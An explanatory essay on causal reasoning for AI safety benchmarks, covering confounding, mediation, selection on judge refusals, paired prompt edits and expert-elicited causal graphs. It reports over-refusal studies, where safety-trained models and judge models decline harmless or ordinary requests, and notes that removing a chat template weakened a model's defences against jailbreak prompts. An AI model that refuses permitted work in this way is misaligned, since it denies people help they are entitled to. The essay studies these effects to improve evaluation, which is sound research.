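*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AFLite, the method Zhou and colleagues tried on tweets, which discards easily predicted examples. On a filtered version of SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the best model reached 63% accuracy, a drop of 30% from the original. We would expect a lower score if the filter removed shortcuts, but also if it simply selected examples that are hard for models.

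*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the ranking of the tested models generally changed with the model used for filtering. Some of that change may be noise, because the strongest filters left all scores on two datasets between about 35% and 45%, where a few examples can reorder the models. Either way, the ranking on a filtered set is weak evidence about which model is better.

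### Verdicts that a judge declined to give

Selection can also happen after a benchmark is finished, when a team drops cases that have no score. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording a judge model's instructions changes its verdict. It ran 25 judges on 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision. In one task, the judge had to choose which of two passages on COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 about 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 none.

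Dropping items that the judge declines to answer can bias the results. The wording of an item and the sensitivity of its topic can both affect whether the judge answers, and sensitivity may also affect how stable the verdict would have been.

```
wording  -->  refusal  <--  sensitivity of topic  -->  verdict
```

Keeping only the answered items holds refusal fixed and opens this path. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe this as selection on a post-treatment variable, which is a variable that the treatment (here, the wording) can change.

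The alternatives to excluding refusals have problems too. Counting a refusal as a disagreement treats the judge as having given two conflicting verdicts when it did not. Counting it as an ordinary verdict would give a perfect consistency score to a judge that refuses everything. Bellibatlu and colleagues left refusals out of the main score but also calculated how low or high the score could be, depending on the missing verdicts. For Sonnet, the share of matching verdicts could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. That range is too wide to support much of a conclusion, and a single figure would have hidden this uncertainty.

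Restricting the comparison of the three Claude judges to the 187 of 250 items that all of them had answered under both wordings barely changed the estimates. This makes it less likely that the judges differed only because they had answered different items. But those 187 items were themselves selected based on refusals, so the check doesn't show how the judges would have handled the other 63.

JudgeSense tests judges, but the same problem can occur in a safety benchmark if a team compares the harmfulness of two phrasings only among the prompts that a model answered. Suppose a model refuses most dangerous requests in one phrasing and few in the other. The requests it answers in the first phrasing would then be milder on average, which would make that phrasing look safer than it is for any request the model does answer.

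An earlier build of JudgeSense had a different fault: the pair of instruction wordings revealed the right answer every time. The program alternated between correct and incorrect answers and assigned the wording pairs in a fixed rotation, and the two cycles ran in step. Position in the list was therefore a confounder that affected both the wording and the answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed this by assigning the pairs at random, separately for correct and incorrect answers.

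Another of their fixes removed one correlation but created another. In one source of items, people had preferred the longer of two responses in about 70% of usable comparisons, so a judge could do well by always choosing the longer one. The team discarded items where the longer response had won until they were as common as items where the shorter one had won. But it chose which items to discard by the size of the majority, and only from the first group. Annotators were then unanimous on 16% of the items in one group and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at close calls would have seemed biased about length. Matching the two groups on their vote counts solved this.

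None of these faults showed up in the labels or summary statistics. The team found them by asking what a rule that requires no understanding, such as always choosing the longer response, would score. Builders of safety benchmarks could do the same with rules like "refuse every command".

### The total and direct effects of a word

A mediator raises a different problem because it carries part of the effect the team wants to measure. A word can change what a prompt requests, and annotators can also react to the word itself. Suppose a team inserts "kill" into invented prompts at random, so there is no confounding. The word raises the share of dangerous requests from 20% to 60%. The table shows how often annotators apply the harmful label.

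| Request | With "kill" | Without "kill" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90% | 70% |
| Harmless | 30% | 10% |

Overall, 66% of the prompts with the word get a harmful label, compared with 22% of those without it, so the total effect is 44 percentage points. Adjusting for the request compares prompts within each row, where the difference is 20 points. A team that took this for the whole effect would miss more than half of it. Cinelli and colleagues call this mistake overcontrol bias. In the earlier pool of requests about people and Python processes, where annotators judged only the request, the same adjustment would reduce the effect of "kill" to zero.

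The smaller number, 20 points, is the direct effect of the word "kill", which measures how strongly annotators react to it when the request stays the same. A team should use this effect to decide whether its annotators need clearer instructions, but needs the total effect to decide whether a guard model may ignore the word.

A word's direct effect on the label is harder to estimate than its total effect, even when the word is assigned at random. Suppose annotators also see a user's earlier messages, and malicious users make more dangerous requests and write more alarming messages. The word and the user's malice then both affect the request, so adjusting for the request opens the path word → request ← malice → earlier messages → label. This biases the estimate of the direct effect. The total effect can still be estimated without bias because that doesn't require adjusting for the request.

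Cinelli and colleagues give a well-known medical example. Infants of smokers die more often than infants of non-smokers, but among infants with low birth weight the pattern reverses. A low-weight infant whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to have another problem, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, and some of these problems are more dangerous than smoking. The reversal therefore probably doesn't mean that smoking protects low-weight infants. Comparing only low-weight infants adjusts for birth weight, which is affected by both smoking and those other problems.

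### Keeping the useful part of a word's effect

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to use this distinction to repair toxicity classifiers in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*. They worked with the larger of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had examined, in which 76% of the tweets containing "black" were labelled toxic. They argue that earlier methods lost accuracy by suppressing such words altogether, because a word can help to show that a tweet is abusive. They regard a word's influence as useful when it works together with the context, and as misleading when it acts without context.

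Their method starts from the standard definitions. With *x* for the presence of the word and *x\** for its absence, *m* for the mediator's value when the word is present and *m\** for its value when the word is absent, the invented example gives:

```
Total effect      TE  = Y(x, m)  − Y(x*, m*)  =  66 − 22  =  44
Direct effect     NDE = Y(x, m*) − Y(x*, m*)  =  42 − 22  =  20
Indirect effect   TIE = TE − NDE              =  66 − 42  =  24
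```

The 42% is the share of prompts without the word that would get a harmful label if the word were added and the requests stayed the same (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%).

The classifier has three branches. One reads the whole tweet, another reads only words from a published list of slurs, swear words and names of minority groups, and a third combines the two. During training, the classifier merges their outputs into one score. At test time, it calculates that score once normally and once with the first and third branches fixed at constant values, so only the listed words can change the result. It then subtracts the second score from the first, which is meant to leave the useful influence.

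Lu and colleagues report that their method is more accurate and fairer than competing methods. They measure fairness partly by how often the classifier wrongly flags tweets that contain listed words. Whether the method separates useful from misleading influence depends on several assumptions.

The method assumes that a word's direct effect is always misleading. If a slur is banned outright, however, its presence alone breaks the rule, so subtracting its direct effect removes useful information. The method also assumes that any effect passing through the context is useful. If annotators mistake a whole sentence in African American English for abuse, the branches that process the sentence can learn the same mistake, which the subtraction does not remove. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the same annotators' labels, so they may not reveal the problem.

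The causal graph is also questionable because it treats the tweet and its listed words as separate causes of the prediction, with no arrow between them, even though the words are part of the tweet. The branch that processes the whole tweet receives those words too, so a slur's context-independent effect on the prediction could pass through that branch and remain after the subtraction. The word list also can't cover every expression that a classifier might misinterpret.

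The method calculates effects on a classifier's output, where researchers can switch branches off, but they can't do this to an annotator. To measure the direct effect of "kill" on human labels, a team would need prompts that contain the word but make the same request as prompts without it. For "kill a person" and "describe a person", such a pair may not exist, in which case the data can't show how much of the effect is direct.

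### A rule for each kind of variable

The table applies the analysis by Cinelli and colleagues to benchmarks. The target is the total effect unless otherwise noted in a rule. The table covers each variable separately, but whether to adjust for a variable can depend on what else the team adjusts for.

| Kind of variable | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Source of the prompt | Adjust for it |
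| Mediator | Request, if the word changes it | Leave it out for the total effect; for the direct effect, adjust for it and for any common causes of mediator and label |
| Collider, or an effect of one | Whether a model refused the prompt | Leave it out, and avoid selecting prompts by it |
| Effect of the label alone | Whether a prompt survived label balancing | Leave it out; a test for zero effect is still valid |
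| Cause of the label alone | Strictness of a randomly assigned annotator | Adjusting is optional and can make the estimate more precise |
| Cause of the feature alone | A writing template assigned at random | Leave it out |

The last rule holds because adjusting for a random template removes some of the variation in phrasing that the estimate relies on, which makes the estimate less precise. If there is also a hidden confounder, the adjustment can increase the bias it causes. In a simple linear model where the template accounts for half of the variance in phrasing, that bias doubles.

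Once a team has a graph, free software such as dagitty can find valid adjustment sets. Asking an LLM to work from the data alone is riskier. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten LLMs on common errors in causal analysis, including selection bias. When the models answered directly from raw data, they struggled most with mediation and with judging whether results carry over to new settings. Letting them write code helped in every category. Newer models may do better, but they would still need to know how the data was produced.

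Timing is also an unreliable guide, because a variable can be a collider even if its value was fixed before the writer settled on the prompt's final phrasing. Suppose a team collects prompts from several forums. Writers' habits affect their phrasing and their choice of forum, while the topic affects the choice of forum and the harm label. The forum correlates with phrasing and with the label, so even an expert could mistake it for a confounder. But adjusting for it opens the path phrasing ← habits → forum ← topic → label, which is otherwise blocked.

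If annotators also see the forum's name and react to it, not adjusting for the forum is wrong too, because the path phrasing ← habits → forum → label is then open. The team needs a record of either the writers' habits or both the forum and the topic, so that it can adjust for them.

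## Checking a suspected feature by editing prompts

A team without such records can still rewrite its prompts and run the model again. This is a serious objection to using causal graphs at all, because inferring the effect of phrasing from old data seems pointless if an experiment can measure it. Epidemiologists rely on causal graphs partly because they can't make people smoke, but an evaluator can turn a command into a question in seconds.

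### What an edit can establish

A paired edit consists of two versions of a prompt that should differ in one feature only. In the hypothetical benchmark where red-teamers prefer how-to phrasing, suppose a guard model flags prompts at these rates:

| Source | Phrasing | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | How-to | 400 | 90% |
| Red team | Other | 100 | 80% |
| Ordinary | How-to | 100 | 20% |
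| Ordinary | Other | 400 | 10% |

The model flags 76% of the how-to prompts and 24% of the others, a gap of 52 percentage points. The team then writes a second version of every prompt, with the same request in the other phrasing, and runs the model on all 2,000. If the model flags the new prompts at the same rates as originals with the same source and phrasing, it flags 55% of the how-to versions and 45% of the others. Phrasing therefore accounts for 10 points of the original gap, and the mix of requests accounts for the rest.

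Adjusting for source would also give 10 points, but only because this example has no other common cause. Editing works without that assumption because every request appears in both versions, so the two groups can't differ in source, topic or writers' habits, even if nobody recorded them. Positivity isn't a problem either, because the team writes the missing prompts itself. The objection is right that a good edit is better than adjustment for measuring how a model responds to a feature.

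### What an edit leaves open

The harm label is a separate outcome from the model's verdict, and a rewritten prompt doesn't have one yet. Copying the original prompt's label assumes that phrasing doesn't affect the label, which may be what the team wants to test. Annotators therefore have to label both versions, preferably with each person seeing only one, since someone who remembers the first version may repeat their first answer. Assigning versions to annotators at random removes confounding here too.

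New labels show how the new annotators react to edited prompts, which may not explain the original labels. If the original team labelled prompts by source alone, phrasing did not affect their labels, even if it affects the new ones. Explaining the existing correlation requires a record of how the original prompts and labels were produced.

An evaluator also has to decide what an edit should hold fixed. Changing "kill a person" to "describe a person" removes "kill" but also changes the request, so the comparison measures the total effect of the word. Changing it to "end a person's life" keeps the request and measures something closer to the direct effect. A guard model's output should change after the first edit but not the second. To choose between the edits, the evaluator has to decide whether the request mediates the word's effect on the output, which is an assumption about the causal graph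 whether or not the evaluator draws it.

Finally, an edit tests one model at a time. A correlation that doesn't affect today's guard models is still in the benchmark, and a later model trained on similar data could come to rely on it.

### The same words in a harmless request

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of alarming words in safety prompts. It studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The baseline was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to refuse harmful requests with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. This training raised the model's average refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.67% to 74.33% across three tests of over-refusal.

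To find out why, Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts. They masked the tokens (words or parts of words) of each prompt one at a time and measured how much the probability of a refusal changed. They then gave GPT-4o the most influential tokens, at most 15 and never more than half of the prompt, and it wrote a harmless request around them. For instance, terms from a hacking request might reappear in a question about auditing one's own system.

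| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless partners |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.67% | 94.67% |
| After the DeShortcut-Align repair | 98.00% | 32.67% |

The baseline model refused 142 of the 150 harmless prompts. Mislabeled prompts can't explain this, since a human expert who checked prompts made this way judged 98.67% of them harmless. The model barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones that used the same vocabulary.

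Liu and colleagues conclude that the model depended on the words. This is the most likely explanation, but the experiment lacks a control group of harmless prompts that GPT-4o wrote without those words. If the model had refused 90% of those as well, the words would explain very little. The model didn't refuse everything, since it still solved 91.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, but those problems differ from security questions in much more than vocabulary.

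The repair trains the model on more of these harmless partners, and on prompts with the formatting hidden. In a version trained on example responses, without reinforcement learning, average over-refusal was 48.67%. Adding harmless prompts built around the most influential tokens cut this to 28.00%. Using randomly chosen tokens instead cut it to 35.33%, a reduction about two thirds as large, but weakened the model's defences more. This suggests that finding the right words matters less than the method implies, though it doesn't show that the words are unimportant, because a random half of a harmful prompt will often include its alarming words.

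Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner paired edit on formatting. They removed the chat template, which is the fixed set of markers and instructions around a user's message, and left the message unchanged. The model trained on example responses responded safely to 99.04% of one set of harmful requests with the template and 77.74% without it. For the same model before safety training, removing the template made almost no difference (35.14% and 34.51%). The user's words are identical in both versions, so nobody has to judge whether the edit preserved the request.

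### Screening features on real data first

Paired edits require a suspect, and a dataset may contain hundreds. *UNMASK*, which uses an LLM to propose patterns that a task doesn't logically require, narrows them down before editing anything:

1. GPT-4o looks at examples without their labels and writes each proposed pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical filter keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
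3. A screen looks at real examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label more often there than when the pattern is absent, the pattern passes.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of real examples while trying to preserve the correct label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second LLM checks the label.

A feature counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's average probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01. Finding the patterns and generating the edits for one dataset cost under $10 in LLM fees.

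On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 10 remained after filtering. All 10 passed the screen on both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed only nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The screen compares different sentences, so anything else that tends to appear with a pattern can raise the error rate, whereas the edits compare versions of the same sentence. Removing three of the patterns hardly changed RoBERTa's predictions.

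The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test on both classifiers. It combines a word like "always" in one sentence with a word like "never" in the other, and it multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by about 10. *UNMASK* presents this result as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model, but the test had only 27 pairs, too few to tell whether the classifiers used the pattern. The average drop of 7.4 points was also larger than the drops for two patterns that BERT did rely on.

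Some of the confirmed effects may also be due to edits that changed the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had done so, counting borderline cases strictly. If 10% of all the edits changed the label, a perfect classifier could show an average drop of up to 10 points, and four of BERT's nine confirmed effects were smaller than that. Changed labels are an unlikely explanation for two of those four, because RoBERTa barely reacted to the same edits, but they could still explain the other two.

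Edits to comments labelled for toxicity show why a large effect doesn't make a feature spurious. All 10 patterns passed on both classifiers. Removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points, and removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8, the largest effect. Insults often make a comment toxic, so a classifier should give them some weight. Each edit removed all the listed patterns in a comment at once, so these figures are upper limits.

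In film reviews, by contrast, none of the 13 sentiment patterns that *UNMASK* could test had a significant effect on BERT. *UNMASK* treats this as the correct result because words like "terrible" are what the task measures. A simpler explanation is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a good classifier would still predict a negative review if "terrible" became "dreadful". The edits measure reliance on particular wording, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether that reliance is a fault.

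### Edits that change several things at once

Changing one feature of a text usually changes others. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) connects this to a known problem in causal inference. An intervention is ill-defined if it can be done in several ways with different effects. "Make the patient female" could mean replacing "male" with "female", changing every pronoun or adding a sentence. A model may react differently to each, so there is no single effect of the patient's gender to estimate, and the problem is worse for vaguer edits such as "make the prompt less alarming".

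One remedy is to specify the edit more precisely, as with the removal of the chat template. Another is to try several versions of the edit and see whether the effect is stable. When neither is practical, a researcher can try to cancel the unwanted changes or measure how large they are.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2025) try to cancel the unintended changes from rewriting by rewriting each text twice. They study reward models, which score responses during LLM training. When they asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a response, it also corrected typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling. They therefore have GPT-4o change the attribute back and compare the two rewrites, which both have the typos corrected.

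Let *R* be the score, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be the LLM's rewrite of text *y* with the attribute present (*w* = 1) or absent (*w* = 0). The estimated effect for one text is

```
attribute present in y:   R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

attribute absent from y:  R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
```

Averaging over all the texts gives the RATE estimate. Reber and colleagues tested it on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. The table gives the scores for two of their examples.

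| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Across the full set of reviews, the RATE estimate stayed near zero as more typos were added, while the single-rewrite estimate became more negative. The correction also changes results for real reward models. Comparing unedited long and short responses from existing datasets suggests that the models strongly favour length, but RATE gives a much smaller effect.

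The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on whether the LLM is adding or removing the attribute, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. A guard model's probability of harm may break the second assumption, since a small change in wording can shift the probability a lot when it is at 50% but hardly at all when it is at 99%.

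Alarming words could easily break the first. Suppose such a word adds 10 points to a guard model's risk score. When an LLM removes the word, it also softens the request, which lowers the score by another 40 points, but adding the word changes nothing else. A prompt with the word starts at 90, falls to 40 when the LLM removes it, and rises to 50 when the LLM adds it back. RATE compares the last two scores, so it correctly gives 10. A prompt without the word starts at 80, rises to 90 when the LLM adds it, and falls to 40 when the LLM removes it, so RATE gives 50. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the average is 30, three times the true effect. Comparing each original prompt with a single rewrite would also give 30.

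Yang and colleagues instead measure how much a model reacts to harmless rewording and use that as the baseline. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance.

In their full method, an LLM paraphrases each prompt, changing about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit did. A statistical test checks whether the targeted edit moves the model's output further than the paraphrase does. They applied the method to MedPerturb, a medical dataset whose creators had reported that LLMs were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, roughly what chance would produce at a 5% threshold. The method did detect a clear gender bias when models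 guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can find real effects.

This comparison should account for the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose how-to phrasing and a neutral paraphrase each change a guard model's verdict on 150 of 1,000 prompts. The paraphrase changes 75 verdicts to "harmful" and 75 to "harmless", while how-to phrasing changes 140 to "harmful" and 10 to "harmless". Only the how-to phrasing makes the model flag more prompts, by 13 percentage points. Yang and colleagues use a regression to detect such one-sided effects. They also recommend comparing the model's probabilities, since a fall from 95% to 85% leaves the answer unchanged.

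However, a paraphrase of a harmful prompt may not be a neutral baseline. If an LLM softens the request while rewording it, a guard model's verdicts will change a lot, and a real effect of the feature could then look no bigger than noise. People would need to check that the paraphrases preserve the original request. The DeShortcut-Align experiment also needs a comparison with paraphrases, as does *UNMASK*, which tests its effects against zero.

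### When edits and adjustment disagree

Editing prompts is better for finding out how a particular guard model reacts to a feature, or how annotators react if the team can pay for new labels. Adjustment is necessary when the question is why a feature correlates with a benchmark's existing labels, or when no edit can change the feature without changing the request. Neither method can show whether a model should react to the feature, because that depends on whether the feature is necessary to the harm.

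If a team can use both prompt edits and adjustment on the same outcome, a disagreement between the two estimates may mean the graph is missing an arrow. In the hypothetical benchmark, suppose how-to phrasing raises the guard model's flag rate by 10 points according to the edits, but by 25 points after adjusting for source. If the missing arrow runs from request to phrasing, adjusting for the request as well should bring the two estimates closer together.

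The edits could also be at fault. An LLM that softens a request whenever it writes "How do I" would hide part of the effect of phrasing. Readers could detect this by comparing the requests in a sample of pairs. Both figures could also be right but concern different kinds of how-to phrasing. Red-teamers may write "how do I do this without getting caught", while an LLM asked for how-to phrasing writes something blander. The team would then have to decide which kind of phrasing it wants to study.

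If the two figures agree, the adjustment set is probably good enough for the guard model's verdicts, but it could still be wrong for the harm labels. The guard model receives only the text. If the red-team prompts that use how-to phrasing also went to stricter annotators, that would affect the labels but not the verdicts, so no comparison based on the model could reveal it.

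## How domain experts supply a causal graph

An elicited graph is a causal graph drawn from what people say they know, not learned from data. It usually has to combine the knowledge of several people. The person who assigned the prompts would know whether some of them went to stricter annotators, but may not know what makes a request dangerous. A specialist who does may have no idea how the team built the dataset.

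### Who knows what

Specialists such as chemists, doctors and security researchers know what makes a request dangerous, which isn't always clear from its wording. Anthropic's recommendations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) note that a request, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, can carry a high risk of harm that the user doesn't intend. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats both "How do I make homemade fireworks?" and an openly alarming question about explosive devices as tests for high-risk information. Judging how far the answers to those two questions would overlap requires a chemist.

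Dataset builders know where the prompts came from, which filters the team applied, and who labelled which batch. A subject specialist could not have guessed, for example, why the wording revealed the right answer in the early version of JudgeSense.

Annotators know how they actually chose the labels, which may differ from the method in the written guidelines. For example, an annotator might report that she marked every prompt with an unfamiliar drug name as harmful, to be safe.

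Anthropic's post also recommends combining technical and domain expertise. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, technical researchers help decide how to sample and score responses, while domain experts identify realistic risks and say what an appropriate response would be. The domain experts might be psychologists, biologists or political scientists, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic's shorter guide, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, calls for clinical and subject experts to help with both design and validation, particularly for cases on the border between pass and fail. It also recommends checking automated graders against expert labels and reporting how often they agree.

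This advice is mostly about getting the right label or score. To explain a correlation in an existing benchmark, we need to know how its labels came about, even if they are wrong. A dataset builder or an annotator often knows this better than a subject specialist.

### A workshop in four phases

The most detailed account of building a causal graph with a group of experts comes from health research. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, wanted to study online consultations in England's National Health Service, in which patients and staff exchange written messages instead of meeting or talking by phone. Little had been published about the effects of these consultations, so the researchers invited 20 people who knew the subject: three patients, six health professionals, six researchers, three commissioners (who plan and buy health services) and two industry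 representatives. In a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop, participants worked in three mixed groups, each with a facilitator.

In the first phase, brainstorming, the group draws a rough graph. The facilitator asks someone to explain the intervention so that everyone means the same thing by it. The group then lists the outcomes it expects and the factors that determine who gets the intervention, and connects them with arrows, if possible writing down a reason for each arrow.

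In the second phase, refinement, the group concentrates on a single outcome. The facilitator starts from a saturated graph, in which every pair of variables is connected, and asks which arrows the group can remove and how confident it is that the two variables are unrelated. Leaving out an arrow is the stronger claim because it rules out an effect, whereas including one allows for an effect of any size. People who start from a blank page can leave out arrows without considering them. The facilitator also asks for any missing common causes of the intervention and the outcome.

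In the third phase, exposition, the research team shows the experts graphs it has drawn from published studies and asks whether they agree with the mechanism and which arrows or variables they would add or remove.

In the last phase, reconciliation, the research team combines the graphs, applies the backdoor criterion and sends the result back to the experts to check. For the effect of online consultations on the use of hospital services, the final adjustment set had 15 confounders. Seven of these, including age, income and health condition, appeared in both the experts' graph and the team's. Six came only from the team, and two, the patient's level of English and digital literacy, came only from the experts.

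Only two of the 15 confounders came from the workshop, but both could plausibly affect who writes to a doctor online, and the team had missed them in its reading of the literature. The experts also had little time. A saturated graph of 15 confounders, an intervention and an outcome has 136 arrows, so going through them all in one half-hour session would leave about 13 seconds for each. The groups instead spent the refinement session looking for confounders, and the research team filled in many of the remaining arrows afterwards.

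The lack of time hurt the third phase most. Rodrigues and colleagues had to email their literature-based graphs to the participants after the workshop, and few replied. The six confounders that only the team had proposed therefore entered the final graph with little checking by the experts. The team had also summarised the discussions and merged the graphs, so its views may have carried more weight than they were meant to. The team suggests spreading the phases over several sessions.

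They also give practical rules for choosing variables. A variable should be specific and measurable, so "years of schooling" is better than "education". The experts should name the variables that matter, including any that nobody has recorded. Otherwise, a confounder that is missing from the data will also be missing from the graph, and nobody will know that the estimate is biased.

### Drawing, listing and talking

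Rodrigues and colleagues expected participants to draw their own variables and arrows on a shared slide. That proved too difficult for people who had never used causal graphs, so the facilitator drew for them as they talked. The researchers recommend having two facilitators, one to lead the discussion and one to draw, and using dagitty or similar software instead of slides.

Talking is the easiest method for the expert, but it leaves much of the interpretation to the facilitator who draws the graph. If an annotator says "the red-team prompts were nastier", the facilitator has to decide whether she means the requests or their wording. Having experts draw the graph themselves avoids this step and lets them see whole paths, provided they understand what an arrow means.

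A third option is to list every pair of variables and ask the expert about each in turn. The expert can answer without knowing any graph theory, and a blank entry shows that nobody has considered the pair. But the list grows quickly, from 15 pairs for six variables to 190 for 20. Experts can also easily mistake an indirect effect for a direct one when they look at two variables in isolation. For example, an expert may correctly say that a prompt's source affects its harm label, even though the effect runs entirely through what the prompt requests.

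### Graphs from published studies

The team made its own graphs in the workshop using ESC-DAGs, a method for building a causal graph from existing research. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* (Ferguson, McCann and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with an imaginary study of whether parents' past drinking affects how much their adolescent children drink. The study controls for the child's sex and use of other substances.

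The first stage, mapping, is to draw the graph that the study implies. An arrow runs from the parents' drinking to the child's, and arrows run from each control variable to both, because controlling for a variable suggests that the researchers considered it a confounder. The confounders are also connected to each other.

The second stage, translation, tests each arrow and its reverse. The reviewer asks whether the supposed cause came before the effect, whether the causal link is plausible, and whether any theory supports it. The reviewer can remove an arrow that fails either of the first two tests, but a lack of supporting theory isn't enough to remove one. Finally, the reviewer imagines the whole sample with the cause set to one value and then to another, and asks whether the average outcome would differ.

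In the example, a child's substance use can't have affected what the parents drank years earlier, so the arrow between them is reversed and substance use becomes a mediator. The child's sex doesn't affect the parents' past drinking either, so it affects only the outcome. The imaginary study therefore controlled for two variables that weren't confounders, and adjusting for substance use would hide part of the effect of the parents' drinking.

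In the third stage, integration, reviewers collect the surviving arrows from all the studies into one graph and merge variables that measure nearly the same thing. They put any new pair of variables through the same tests. When Ferguson and colleagues combined the imaginary study with a real one, they found that none of the variables in the two studies confounded the effect of parents' drinking. That conclusion covers only the variables those studies measured, so family income, for instance, could still be a confounder. Reviewers following the method are also supposed to add important variables that the literature has missed.

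Reviewers record their reasons in a decision log, so a reader who disagrees with an arrow can find out why it is there. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments remain subjective.

In safety research, ESC-DAGs would catch some of the mistakes described earlier. If a study of phrasing and harm labels had controlled for whether a model refused the prompt, the mapping step would record refusal as a confounder. The translation step would then reverse the arrow between refusal and phrasing, because a model can't refuse a prompt before someone has written it. This timing test would not catch a collider like the forum in the earlier example. Few studies have estimated what affects harm labels, so most of the arrows in a benchmark's graph would have to come from people who worked on the benchmark.

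### Choosing the next question

Experts have limited time, and some questions are more useful than others. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) proposes a method, CaPE, for choosing which pair of variables to ask about next.

CaPE starts with many candidate graphs, usually produced by an algorithm that searches for causal structures consistent with the data. Data alone often isn't enough to choose between these graphs, as with the pooled figures for commands and questions, so each graph has a weight representing its probability. For one pair of variables at a time, the expert says whether the first directly affects the second, the second directly affects the first, or neither directly affects the other. After each answer, the method multiplies every graph's weight by the probability that the expert would have given that answer if the graph were true, then rescales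 the weights to add up to 1.

The expert can be wrong. In CaPE's model of the expert, mistakes are more likely when the effect is weak, and two settings control how reliably the expert detects an arrow and its direction. The best next question is the one with the highest expected information gain:

```
EIG = H(answer) − average over graphs of H(answer | graph)
```

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is certain and about 1.58 bits when all three answers are equally likely. The first term measures how unsure we are about what the expert will say. The second measures how unsure we would still be about the answer if we knew the true graph, because the expert makes mistakes.

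Suppose a benchmark team has four equally probable graphs, and the expert answers correctly 80% of the time and gives each wrong answer 10% of the time. This model of the expert is simpler than CaPE's. Entropies are in bits.

| Pair of variables | What the four graphs contain | H(answer) | Average H(answer given graph) | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and phrasing | Two have request → phrasing, one the reverse, one no arrow | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
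| Source and annotators | Three have source → annotators, one no arrow | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Source and phrasing | All have source → phrasing | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |

The team should ask the expert about request and phrasing. If the expert says the request affects the phrasing, the combined weight of the two graphs with that arrow rises from 50% to 89%. The graphs don't differ on source and phrasing, so asking about that pair would waste time.

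The second term in the formula also keeps us from asking people about things they don't know. A chemist who has to guess how the team assigned its annotators gives very unpredictable answers, so the first term is high. But the answers would be just as unpredictable if we knew the true graph, so the second term is equally high and the gain is zero.

Bonilla and colleagues tested CaPE on artificial graphs, protein-signalling data and a gene-perturbation benchmark. CaPE found the right graph with fewer questions than methods that chose pairs at random or by uncertainty alone. The experts in these tests appear to have been simulated, since the paper also varies how their answers depart from the assumed model. The results are therefore good evidence that the selection rule works when answers roughly fit that model, but they can't show how well a real annotator or chemist would answer.

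CaPE has two other limitations for work on benchmarks. It assumes that the list of variables includes every common cause, so it leaves out the question of whether anything is missing, which Rodrigues and colleagues asked repeatedly. It also tries to learn the whole graph, although a benchmark team may only need a valid adjustment set. If two graphs lead to the same set, an expert's time is better spent on something other than choosing between them.

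### Combining several experts' answers

Rodrigues and colleagues combined graphs by keeping every confounder that anyone had proposed. This protects against omitting one, but it assumes that each proposed variable is a confounder. If one expert mistakes a collider for a confounder, the combined set includes that collider. Large adjustment sets also make positivity harder to satisfy.

Combining experts' graphs by majority vote on each arrow can produce a cycle, even if no expert's graph contains one. For example, three experts might each leave out a different one of the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A, and include the other two. Each arrow would then have two votes out of three, and the combined graph would run from A to B to C and back to A. Voting can also let two experts who are guessing outvote the only one who knows how prompts were assigned.

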